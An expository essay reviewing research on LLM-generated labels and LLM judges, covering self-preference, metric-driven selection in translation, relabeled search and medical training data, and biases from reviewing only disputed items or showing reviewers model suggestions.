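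Pombal and colleagues tested indirect interference by training a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked the examples either at random or using one of three metrics. The table shows results for English-to-Chinese translation. BLEU is an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a human translation.

| Who chose the training data | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU |
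|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.16 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 24.16 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 23.07 |

On each of the three metrics, the model trained on data selected with that metric scored best. But the best model trained on data selected with a different metric still achieved 82% to 90% of the same gain over random data, so most of the gain did not depend on using the same metric to select the data and score the model. The three metrics may share some biases, because developers train most such metrics on similar data, but BLEU also improved with all three selections. The selected data was therefore probably better than random data, but the scores can't show which metric selected the best data, because each metric gave the highest score to its own selection.

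Direct interference distorted the scores more. Pombal and colleagues had a larger system, Tower-v2-7B, produce 20 candidate translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose one. They compared the chosen translation with the system's default translation.

| Who chose the translation | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (default translation) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
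| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to score translations. Each gave higher scores when it chose the translations and slightly lower scores when the other did. BLEU fell by more than four points in both cases. This does not prove that the translations got worse, because BLEU also penalizes good translations that use different words, and scores from several other neural metrics rose. The same pattern appeared with LLM judges. When Prometheus 2, an open model trained to evaluate text, chose Chinese-to-English translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET's score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

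At WMT24, an international translation competition, the larger Tower system used COMET to choose its translations. It came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but human evaluators did not rank it first in all of them. The automatic ranking combined versions of two other metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, so replacing COMET with related metrics was not enough to remove the advantage.

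Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct COMET's scores by predicting them from other metrics. The correction barely changed how well the scores matched human rankings when they compared the Tower system with all its competitors (0.8278 with the correction, 0.8277 without, where 1 is perfect). Among only the strongest systems, the match improved slightly, from 0.678 to 0.685.

### When a judge prefers its own answers for good reason

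A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check every answer. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others. Models that solved more of the tasks preferred their own answers more often, but they were also better judges.

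To see how much of this preference was justified, Chen and colleagues looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a math problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. For the strongest Qwen and Llama models, the figure was between 81% and 89% on the other two kinds of task. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer to a math problem was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. On factual questions it did so 73% of the time.

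Both results can be true because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge has the correct answer to 96 of 100 such problems and always picks it, but also picks its own wrong answer on three of the other four. It then prefers its own answer 99 times and is right in 96 of them, yet it chooses wrongly on three of the four problems where the other model was right. Those few problems can decide a close comparison between labelers.

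Still, a judge may choose its own wrong answer without favoring itself. A model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognize the correct solution, and could then prefer anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026). For questions the judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and counted as self-preference only the judge's extra preference for its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way remained.

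Models differed in whether they favored their own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers. On math problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 32.9% chance of being better than the correct ones, slightly less than it gave other models' wrong answers. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance, 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models', although this result is based on only 50 questions.

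If judges accept everyone's wrong answers to hard questions equally often, they make a benchmark less accurate without favoring either labeler. But the baseline can also hide an advantage that comes from sharing the judge's mistakes. When the replacement came from a related model with the same misconception as the judge, any preference for that misconception canceled out in the comparison. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, which is evidence against judges preferring their own wording. A model trained on the judge's labels would still gain from shared mistakes even if the judge didn't favor its own answers.

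## What do published gains from relabeled training data show?

To interpret a published gain, we need to know who made each set of training labels, who made the benchmark, and what else the researchers measured. In an early example, *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct without human labels to judge answers. They had the model answer a question and then a slightly altered version of it, and treated the second answer as the worse reply to the original question. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs, rose from 75.4% before this training to 88.3% after it. This gain shows that the machine-made labels were useful, but not that they were better than human ones.

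### Search passages wrongly marked irrelevant

Thakur and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to recheck passages in MS MARCO, also measured how the corrected labels affected search models. They published their method, RLHN ("relabeling hard negatives"), in November 2025 as *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*. A hard negative is a passage that closely resembles the query but counts as irrelevant, usually by default. Developers use such passages to teach a model fine distinctions.

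The training data had about 680,000 examples from seven datasets. The relabeling took two stages because GPT-4o cost about eight times as much as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini first checked the hard negatives and found at least one seemingly relevant passage in 449,000 examples. GPT-4o then rechecked those examples and confirmed 356,000 of them, nearly all from MS MARCO. Neither model could change the label of a passage that people had marked as relevant, so the method could correct false negatives but not false positives.

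Thakur and colleagues then tried three treatments:

- remove the whole example if it contains a flagged passage
- remove only the flagged passage
- relabel the flagged passage as relevant

When relabeling, they dropped examples with more than seven flagged passages, because the query was probably too vague.

They trained two retrievers, E5 (base) with 110 million parameters and Qwen2.5-7B with 7.6 billion. A retriever is the model that finds candidate passages for a search engine. They tested both on BEIR, a collection of datasets built by people, and on AIR-Bench, which LLMs generated without human involvement. The scores are NDCG for the top ten results.

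| Retriever | Training data | BEIR, all 16 datasets | BEIR, 7 unseen datasets | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | Original | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.368 |
| E5 | Example removed | 0.506 | 0.423 | 0.364 |
| E5 | Passage removed | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.374 |
| E5 | Passage relabeled | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.386 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 0.504 | 0.441 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Passage removed | 0.502 | 0.433 | 0.348 |
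| Qwen2.5-7B | Passage relabeled | 0.518 | 0.454 | 0.365 |

"Unseen" datasets are those that contributed nothing to the training data. E5 gained 2.0 points (hundredths of NDCG) on them, although the figure in the paper's text is 3.2.

Relabeling worked best for both retrievers on both benchmarks. Removing the doubtful passages helped E5 only a little and did not help Qwen2.5-7B at all, so most of the gain from relabeling must come from the newly added relevant passages. If the original labels had only been inconsistent, and therefore hard to learn from, removal should have produced most of the gain. The added passages may help because GPT-4o labeled them correctly, because the benchmarks' relevance criteria match GPT-4o's, or because training then includes a wider variety of relevant passages for each query.

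The gains are also fairly small. Before any relabeling, Thakur and colleagues dropped eight of the 15 datasets in the original training collection. This raised E5's average on 14 BEIR datasets from 0.519 to 0.529, about as much as relabeling the rest did.

### Does AIR-Bench share GPT-4o's bias?

E5 gained 1.8 points on AIR-Bench, which is AI-generated, but only 0.7 on the human-built benchmark. We would expect this gap if the LLMs used to build AIR-Bench shared GPT-4o's errors or conventions, much as related teachers and judges did in the preference leakage experiments.

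However, the training data includes examples from several BEIR datasets and none from AIR-Bench, so the fairer comparison is with the seven unseen BEIR datasets. On those, E5 gained 2.0 points, slightly more than on AIR-Bench, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 1.3 points, compared with 1.7 on AIR-Bench. Most of the apparent extra gain on the AI-generated benchmark therefore disappears.

Some shared bias remains possible. One dataset, Robust04, contributed a lot to E5's gain on the unseen datasets. Without it, the average gain on the other six was 1.4 points, which is 0.4 points less than on AIR-Bench. However, gains within AIR-Bench ranged from nothing for healthcare to 3.9 points for finance, so a 0.4-point difference between benchmarks is weak evidence of shared bias.

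### Why did some human-judged datasets improve and others not?

Human-labeled datasets also differ in how thoroughly people judged them. Robust04, TREC-COVID and TREC-NEWS come from TREC, where assessors judge many results for each query. NQ, HotpotQA and FEVER usually have only one or two labeled passages per query. The training data includes examples from all three of these datasets. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost after relabeling. One of the models is a re-ranker based on Qwen2.5-3B, which sorted the top 100 passages found by the original E5.

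| Dataset | Judgments per query | In the training data | E5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | Many | No | +5.5 | +3.9 | +5.8 |
| TREC-COVID | Many | No | +2.6 | +1.8 | +2.6 |
| TREC-NEWS | Many | No | +1.9 | −0.7 | +2.0 |
| NQ | Few | Yes | −0.4 | +2.6 | +0.6 |
| HotpotQA | Few | Yes | −0.2 | +2.5 | −0.2 |
| FEVER | Few | Yes | −0.7 | +0.9 | −0.5 |

E5's score on Robust04 rose from 0.442 to 0.497, which accounts for nearly half of its total gain on BEIR. This result is also the hardest to attribute to a bias shared with GPT-4o, which cannot have influenced TREC's assessors because they judged these documents two decades before it existed. GPT-4o may have been trained on the public judgments, but this would hardly have helped it relabel passages from other datasets.

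Shared conventions are harder to rule out. TREC's assessors have traditionally counted a document as relevant if they would use any part of it in a report on the topic, which is a broader standard than whether a passage answers a question. If GPT-4o labels leniently, a retriever trained on its labels may learn a standard closer to Robust04's, which would raise the retriever's score even if the stricter labels were equally defensible.

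Where people judged few passages, the answer key may instead favor the original labels. *ARHN*, a follow-up, cites an NQ training query about when the United States adopted the Pledge of Allegiance. The passage people had marked as relevant says Congress adopted it in 1942, but another passage that says Congress officially recognized it that year counted as irrelevant. If the test data has similar gaps, a retriever that ranks such an unlabeled passage first loses points for a good result. The human-built benchmark would then share an error with the original training labels, and the small losses on NQ and FEVER would not show that GPT-4o's labels were worse.

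Yet Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.6 points on NQ with the same answer key, so sparse judging does not always hide an improvement. The three thoroughly judged datasets are also all unseen, so the effect of thorough judging is hard to separate from the effect of being unseen. A model trained on the original NQ labels may have learned habits that help on NQ's test, and relabeling may have weakened them. Neither the number of judgments nor familiarity with the dataset explains the whole pattern. Two other BEIR datasets, SciFact and Climate-FEVER, also have few labeled passages per query but no training examples of their own. All three models improved on SciFact, by 0.5 to 1.2 points, and got worse on Climate-FEVER, by 1.0 to 2.7.

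### Did people agree with GPT-4o?

Thakur and colleagues also had three people judge 670 hard negatives, taken from training examples where the method had found at least one relevant passage. They worked independently and did not see the LLMs' answers. Their agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.39, and their agreement with GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.32.

This is modest agreement, but the original labels would have scored lower. They mark all 670 passages as irrelevant, and a labeler that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0, the level expected by chance. GPT-4o therefore found real mistakes. Kappa does not show how many of the relabeled passages people would also have judged relevant, or whether GPT-4o's errors were mostly irrelevant passages marked as relevant.

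Spot checks found mistakes in both GPT-4o's judgments and the original labels. One query asked whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, and GPT-4o accepted a passage about *Food & Wine*, which was not one of the choices. Another query asked when the world's premier professional ice hockey league was established. In the original labels, a passage marked relevant gave 1997, the year the league granted a new team, while a passage marked irrelevant gave the correct year, 1917.

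Overall, the results support a real improvement, though only over labels that nobody had checked.

### More lenient labels can make search worse

*ARHN* is useful mainly because it varied the labeler. An open model, Qwen3, first copied the part of each passage that helped answer the query, if any, and then ranked these excerpts. The method relabeled a hard negative as relevant if its excerpt ranked above that of the passage people had chosen, and removed it from the training data if its excerpt ranked lower. Hard negatives with no excerpt stayed as negative examples.

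The researchers at LG tried this with three sizes of Qwen3 and trained E5 on the results:

| Labeler | Relabeled per query | Removed per query | Kappa with human judgments | BEIR average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.312 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.373 | 0.521 |

With the original labels, the average was 0.508. Qwen3-8B, the smaller labeler, relabeled twice as many passages, agreed less with people, and made the retriever worse. This counts against the idea that BEIR simply rewards leniency, because Qwen3-8B's labels should then have produced the larger gain. The best amount of leniency could still lie between the original labels and Qwen3-8B's.

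The size of E5's gain is less certain. ARHN's scores for E5 with the original labels are identical to Thakur and colleagues' on all 16 datasets, so they apparently did not come from a new training run. Part of the 1.3-point improvement may therefore come from differences in how the two groups trained the model. ARHN's scores for relabeling without removal are also identical to scores in the earlier paper, but those were for removing passages that GPT-4o-mini had flagged, which suggests a copying error. The results for a second retriever, based on Mistral-7B, do not have this problem. Its average score rose from 0.546 to 0.554, and from 0.464 to 0.475 on the unseen datasets.

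ARHN also suggests how relabeling could make labels more useful for training without making them more accurate. A retriever reads only a limited amount of each passage. If the answer comes after the cutoff, the retriever learns little from the passage, even if people correctly marked it as relevant. It can learn more from a relabeled passage with the answer near the start.

### Correcting AI-made labels in medicine

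MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as the risk of being readmitted to the hospital. The original labels were already partly machine-made. GPT-3.5 matched notes with questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts written by the developers calculated the answers. The developers, Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, described the more than 1,000 test cases as manually reviewed (*MedCalc-Bench*, 2024).

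Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found that at least 27% of the benchmark's test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer five times with web search and a code tool, without showing it the original labels. They kept an answer if at least four runs agreed, or in some cases three. This gave usable labels for 887 of the 1,047 test cases, and 286 of those labels conflicted with the originals. In one conflicting case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a patient's hemoglobin value for albumin, which gave a physiologically impossible albumin level. The notes did not mention albumin.

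Three physicians on the research team then answered 50 of the disputed cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched the recomputed label in 37 cases and the original in 10. This resembles the "fair umpire" method in medicine. However, only one physician judged each case, so the rate of disagreement between physicians is unknown.

Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 cases, one with the original labels and the other with Gemini's. Each copy received a reward when its answer matched the label. The table shows each copy's accuracy on several tests, with a range where Ye and colleagues used two settings for generating answers.

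| Test | Source of the answer key | Original labels (%) | Recomputed labels (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed cases | Physicians | 38.4 | 51.9 | 13.5 |
| 887 test cases | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.6 | 71.4 | 8.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench v1.2 | The benchmark's developers | 62.9–63.0 | 63.1–64.1 | 0.2–1.1 |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | The benchmark's developers | 61.6–62.3 | 63.0–64.2 | 1.4–1.9 |
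| MedQA | Medical exams | 78.2 | 78.4–79.2 | 0.2–1.0 |

The physicians' answers are the best evidence here that the gain is real, since neither GPT-4 nor Gemini produced them. But Ye and colleagues chose 50 cases where the two sets of labels disagreed widely, so the 13.5-point gain doesn't estimate the gain on ordinary cases. It also amounts to only about seven cases. The published 95% confidence interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, seems to reflect how much the scores varied during training, not the uncertainty from testing only 50 cases, which gives even a single model's accuracy a standard error of about seven points.

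The 8.7-point gain covers many more cases, but Gemini made both the training labels and the answer key, so it may include a matching advantage. A rough calculation shows how large this could be. If the model trained on Gemini's labels were 13.5 points better on the 286 disputed cases and no better on the rest, it would gain 4.4 points over all 887. The other 4.3 points could come from Gemini's shared errors, or from a real improvement on the undisputed cases. (Using Gemini's answers to correct the benchmark can also favor models that resemble Gemini.)

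The two later versions of the benchmark are a useful check because its original developers made them, replacing about 70% of the test cases and annotations. Any bias in their answer keys would more likely favor the original labels, yet the model trained on the recomputed labels still scored slightly higher. MedQA is more independent of both labelers, but it asks multiple-choice questions instead of requiring a calculation. A small gain there suggests that the new labels did no general harm, but it is only weak evidence that they were right.

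### Errors and conventions in the medical labels

Some of the errors in the original labels come from plain coding mistakes. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 problems in the benchmark's calculator code. One misspelled variable name meant that no patient received the points for liver disease in a score that measures how many serious conditions a person has. Training on such labels rewards a model for leaving those points out.

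Other changes are closer to choices between conventions. Krohn-Grimberghe's corrections include switching to a newer version of the MELD score, which measures the severity of liver disease. Ye and colleagues give the example of converting a methadone dose into an equivalent morphine dose. Older US guidelines multiplied doses above 60 milligrams a day by 12, while the current ones multiply by 4.7, and some states still appear to use the older rule. The notes also often cover weeks or months, with no indication in the question of which day's condition to score.

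Such choices can greatly affect the score. When Krohn-Grimberghe gave GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, the benchmark's own formulas and scoring rules, its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Some of that gain came from the model no longer having to remember the formulas, but the model could also see which version the benchmark counts as correct. Reinforcement learning can teach a model the same thing by rewarding the version used in the training labels.

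Ye and colleagues told Gemini to look up current rules and recommended MDCalc, a website that doctors use for these calculations. The physicians could also consult MDCalc, so their agreement with Gemini may partly reflect a shared reference. This hardly matters for misread laboratory values and programming mistakes, which are wrong under any reasonable convention. But for methadone, the model trained on Gemini's labels may get credit for learning a newer rule.

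The most plausible explanation is therefore that Gemini's labels had fewer errors and that shared conventions also contributed somewhat. But the experiment compared a newer AI model that had search and code tools with an older one whose output went through faulty human-written scripts, so it was not a test of AI against human labelers.

### Whose empathy do the labels measure?

Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, studied a task where the human labels came from the people being measured. Crowd workers read news articles about harm to people or nature and wrote short essays about their reactions. They also rated how strongly they felt six emotions, such as sympathy and tenderness, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was their empathy score. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o used the essays to rate the writers on the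 same six emotions.

Hasan and colleagues left the test labels as the writers' own ratings. If anything, this should favor models trained on other writers' ratings, because both sets of ratings have the same source and may reflect the same habits, such as rushing through the questionnaire.

Hasan and colleagues added a second dataset of essays to the training data and compared labeling it with the writers' ratings to labeling it with an LLM's. They report that LLM labels did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. That matches the results for Llama's labels, but GPT-4o's labels did better in only 3 of 12.

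The 18 comparisons are not independent, because they come from three experiments, each with three measures of performance, and count both the median and the best of five training runs. Some of the best runs also have implausibly small errors, below 0.1, although the median error in the same experiment is above 1.4. On medians alone, Llama's labels won 7 of 9 comparisons and GPT-4o's won 3 of 6.

Llama's labels mostly improved the correlation with the writers' ratings, but in both experiments that tested on the newest dataset, they also increased the typical error. With the small language model RoBERTa, for example, the median correlation rose from 0.485 to 0.513, while the error rose from 1.417 to 1.484. The model got better at ranking writers by the empathy they reported, but worse at predicting their actual ratings. This could happen if Llama orders the essays well but uses the seven-point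 scale differently from the writers.

Hasan and colleagues also tried replacing existing labels. They swapped a writer's rating for Llama's only if the two differed by more than a chosen amount:

| Labels replaced | Median correlation with writers' ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.536 |
| All that differed at all | 0.483 |
| Those that differed by more than 2 points | 0.455 |
| Those that differed by more than 4 points | 0.589 |

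Replacing all the labels with Llama's made the model worse, while replacing only those Llama disagreed with most improved it. This makes it unlikely that the test generally favored Llama's labels. A better explanation is that a few writers had rated their essays carelessly and Llama's labels replaced the worst of those ratings. One writer said "my heart just breaks" for the victims of a war but gave the essay 1.0, the lowest possible rating, while Llama gave it 6.4. The size of the improvement is less reliable, because Hasan and colleagues compared 13 thresholds on a test set of only 83 essays, and the best result was probably due partly to luck.

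They also asked three co-authors to choose between the two labels for the 20 essays with the largest disagreements, without saying which was the LLM's. A majority preferred the LLM's label for 18 of the 20 essays. But the co-authors, like the LLM, judged from the essay alone, so they too would miss strong feelings in someone who wrote a flat summary of the news.

Whether the LLM's labels are better therefore depends on what they are meant to measure. If it is the empathy an essay expresses, the co-authors' choices are reasonable evidence in the LLM's favor, at least for extreme cases. If it is the empathy the writer felt, the writer has information no reader has, and a careful self-rating could be right even when every reader disagrees.

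## Can a benchmark be corrected with help from the model it tests?

Developers can correct a benchmark's errors before using it for comparisons, but experts seldom have time to recheck every item. Developers therefore usually have a model answer the whole benchmark, and people review only the items where its answer differs from the key. The developers then score models on the corrected key, often including the model that selected the items for review. GPT-5.5 selected items this way in the last review of the word-sense benchmark, on which it then scored 95.6%.

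Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used several LLMs to search 15 older benchmarks for errors. They inspected every question that at least one LLM apparently got wrong. One of these begins "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and asks how many bags there were, but the answer key gave 2. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty questions or labels. The procedure finds real errors, but this doesn't make the corrected benchmark fair to every model.

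Medical researchers call the procedure discrepant analysis. They give every patient both a new test and an imperfect reference test. Where the two disagree, they run a third test and change the reference result if the third test contradicts it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers not to estimate accuracy from results altered in this way. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles on testing without a perfect reference, also reports that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased.

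### How the review creates bias

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no items. A human labeler, H, wrote the key, and developers use a machine labeler, M, to look for errors in it. Each labeler is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 810 items, only H is wrong on 90, only M is wrong on another 90, and both are wrong on 10. Reviewers correct the key on the 180 items where H and M disagree, and the developers score both labelers against the corrected key.

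Even with a perfect reviewer, both labelers score too high. Each gets credit for the 820 items on which they agreed and the 90 disagreements where it was right, for a score of 91%. The extra percentage point comes from the 10 shared errors, which nobody reviewed. If H and M were both wrong on 40 items instead, each would score 94%. This could happen if M learned the published key during its own training.

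The unreviewed errors put other models at a disadvantage, though they don't affect the comparison between H and M. A third model that is also 90% accurate, with errors independent of both, would score 89.2%, because it would lose credit for correct answers on about nine of the ten items where the key is still wrong.

A reviewer who leans toward one labeler does more damage:

| Reviewer of the 180 disagreements | H's score | M's score |
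|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 82% |
| Always right | 91% | 91% |
| Tosses a coin | about 91% | about 91% |
| Wrongly sides with M on 30 of its 90 errors | 88% | 94% |
| Always sides with M | 82% | 100% |

If the reviewer wrongly accepts 30 of M's errors, M leads by six points even though the two labelers are equally accurate. Reviewers who trust the published key too much would create the same gap in H's favor.

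A higher score after correction proves little. The FDA notes that even a coin flip would improve a new test's apparent agreement with its reference, because a correction can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Here, a coin flip raises M's score from 82% to 91%, the same increase a perfect reviewer produces.

Correcting the disagreements can move an estimate closer to the truth or further from it. The table shows two invented examples, one from the FDA and one from *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999). The figures are the new test's sensitivity, the share of sick patients who test positive.

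| Example | True sensitivity | Before correction | After correcting only the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 220 patients | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| Hawkins and colleagues, 3,000 patients | 95.6% | 90.0% | 98.6% |

In the FDA's example, the new test misses seven sick patients and the reference test misses six of those seven, so reviewing the disagreements reveals only one of the new test's misses. In the other example, the reference test had missed many patients whom the new test found, so the correction helped more than it hurt. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the corrected figure is always at least as high as the uncorrected one, but either can be closer to the truth.

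### A blind review of factual consistency labels

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four datasets that test whether a text is factually consistent with its source, such as a summary with the original article. GPT-4 and PaLM2 each relabeled 160 test items from each dataset using four different prompts, and the study averaged their answers.

Two of the researchers then reviewed the items where the LLMs disagreed with the original label. They saw the items in random order, without either label, and judged them independently before discussing their differences. The discussion raised their agreement from 75.7% to 93.2%. They may have known that every item was in dispute, but they could not have worked out from that which answer the LLMs had given.

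| Dataset | Type of text | Items where the LLMs disagreed with the label | Items where reviewers found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The reviewers sided with the LLMs in fewer than half of the disagreements overall, so they did not simply defer to the models. However, when the LLMs were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the human labels they disputed were wrong. Developers with little time could review only these high-confidence disagreements, but they would miss other errors.

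The true error rates in these samples may be higher, because Nahum and colleagues kept the original label without review wherever the LLMs agreed with it. They then scored nine models against both the original and the corrected labels, using AUROC:

| Model | Part in the correction | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Chose items for review | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| PaLM2 | Chose items for review | 0.81 | 0.91 |
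| Five other LLMs | None | 0.73–0.81 | 0.82–0.91 |
| DeBERTa-v3, with earlier training on a similar task | None | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | None | 0.84 | 0.80 |

GPT-4 rose from third place to first after helping to choose the items. Most of its gain did not depend on that role, since the five LLMs that had no part in the correction gained 0.09 to 0.11, almost as much as GPT-4 and PaLM2. This comparison cannot rule out a bias toward LLMs in general, because those five may share errors with GPT-4 and PaLM2.

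The two DeBERTa models had trained on the original labels, and the simpler one fell from second place to eighth. Nahum and colleagues suggest that it had learned to mark texts as inconsistent too often, as those labels did. Among the items whose labels the reviewers changed, 58% were consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 marked only 36% as consistent. The original benchmark had therefore ranked a model higher for learning the human labelers' mistakes.

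The correction may still have been somewhat unfair to DeBERTa, because reviewers saw only the items where the LLMs disagreed with the original key. They could therefore catch errors that DeBERTa shared with the key, but not errors that the LLMs shared with it.

Nahum and colleagues also used the LLMs to relabel training data. Changing the labels that the LLMs disputed with high confidence improved the DeBERTa models by up to 4%, while changing labels at random did not help. But the same LLMs had chosen which test labels to review, so a small part of the gain may come from the training and test labels sharing the LLMs' biases. Blind review keeps the reviewers from copying the LLMs, but they cannot correct errors in items the LLMs did not select.

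### When reviewers see the model's answer

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers to test how anchoring affects labels. In the main part, the workers read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination and decided which of 20 labels applied, such as one for speakers influenced by family and friends.

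Some workers had no help, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. Five workers judged each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels as a key for scoring the LLMs:

| Model | Average F1 against unaided workers | Average F1 against workers who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

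The models' answers were the same in both columns, so the whole difference comes from the answer key. Workers found only 4 quotes in which a speaker had based a vaccine decision on data when they labeled without help, and 19 when they had GPT-4's suggestions.

The usual quality checks would not have revealed this influence. Workers who saw suggestions took no less time, did about as well on test questions with clear answers, and mostly felt more confident. They also agreed with each other more. Only 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five workers when they had no help, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. Close agreement among reviewers who have all seen the same suggestion is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

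When annotators anchor on one LLM's answers, other LLMs' scores may also rise. Llama's average F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against the unaided workers' labels, so an answer key that moves toward GPT-4's labels will probably move toward Llama's too. A developer therefore cannot avoid the problem just by using one LLM for suggestions and testing another.

Some of the increase could still reflect better labels, because people with 20 labels to consider will overlook some that apply. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes such omissions in a project that labeled what texts reveal about their speakers. Annotators missed the label "vegetarian" for an Italian remark meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", but an LLM applied it. On the items selected for disagreement, the original annotators missed about half of the cases for many labels. The project showed annotators the LLM's answers only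 after they had recorded their own, so they could notice omissions and their first judgments were preserved.

The conditions in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues also favored anchoring, because the labels were subjective and the annotators had no special training. The researchers did not test whether experts would accept suggestions as readily, and suggestions probably have less influence when labels are clearly defined.

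### The lung-clot study

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial AI software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on CT scans. The study compared the software's results with the radiologists' original reports for 3,316 patients. It did not review cases where the two agreed, and its reviewers saw the AI's answer.

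The software and the radiologist agreed that 633 patients had a clot and that 2,588 did not, and the researchers accepted those answers without review. A chest radiologist and another doctor independently reviewed the remaining 95 patients, and a third reader settled any disagreements. All three could see the scan, the original radiologist's report and the software's output.

| | Software | Radiologists' reports |
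|---|---|---|
| Clots missed | 23 | 60 |
| False alarms | 2 | 9 |
| Sensitivity | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The reviewers sided with the software in 69 cases and with the original radiologist in 25. The published counts leave one patient unexplained. Anchoring would have to be strong to account for the software's whole lead. The two would be equal if the reviewers had wrongly favored the software in 22 of those 69 cases and never wrongly favored the radiologist.

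Such mistakes are possible because 46 of the 60 clots that radiologists had missed were in the smallest branches of the lung's arteries, and Langius-Wiffen and colleagues note that readers often disagree about small clots and diagnose too many of them. But the reviewers also saw the original report, which could have influenced them in the radiologist's favor. In a similar study that Langius-Wiffen and colleagues cite, a radiologist who saw the software's output still judged that it raised more false alarms than the original reports.

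Langius-Wiffen and colleagues argue that errors shared by the software and the radiologists would not have affected the comparison. Shared errors would not change which of them made more errors, but shared misses would make the published sensitivities too high. If both had missed a clot in 1% of the 2,588 patients they agreed had none, the software's sensitivity would be 93.4% and the radiologists' 88.4%. The software would keep nearly the same lead, but both would have missed considerably more clots than the study reports.

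### Which safeguards work

To avoid anchoring, reviewers should see neither the old label nor the machine's. If they see a yes-or-no label and know that the machine's label differs, they can infer the machine's answer. Nahum and colleagues hid both labels from reviewers, and the physicians who judged disputed cases from MedCalc-Bench saw neither label. Blinding does not help if the reviewers hold a misconception that the machine's labels also reflect, or if they follow the same labeling convention as the machine.

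To estimate how many errors the labelers share, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the items where the labels match. In the 1,000-item example, H and M agree on 820 items. If reviewers check a fifth of these and find two errors, they can estimate ten in all. Subtracting ten from M's 910 apparently correct answers gives its true accuracy of 90%. An estimate based on two errors is very uncertain, but reviewers would have no estimate without the sample. Mixing the sampled items with the disputed ones also prevents reviewers from assuming that every item is in dispute.

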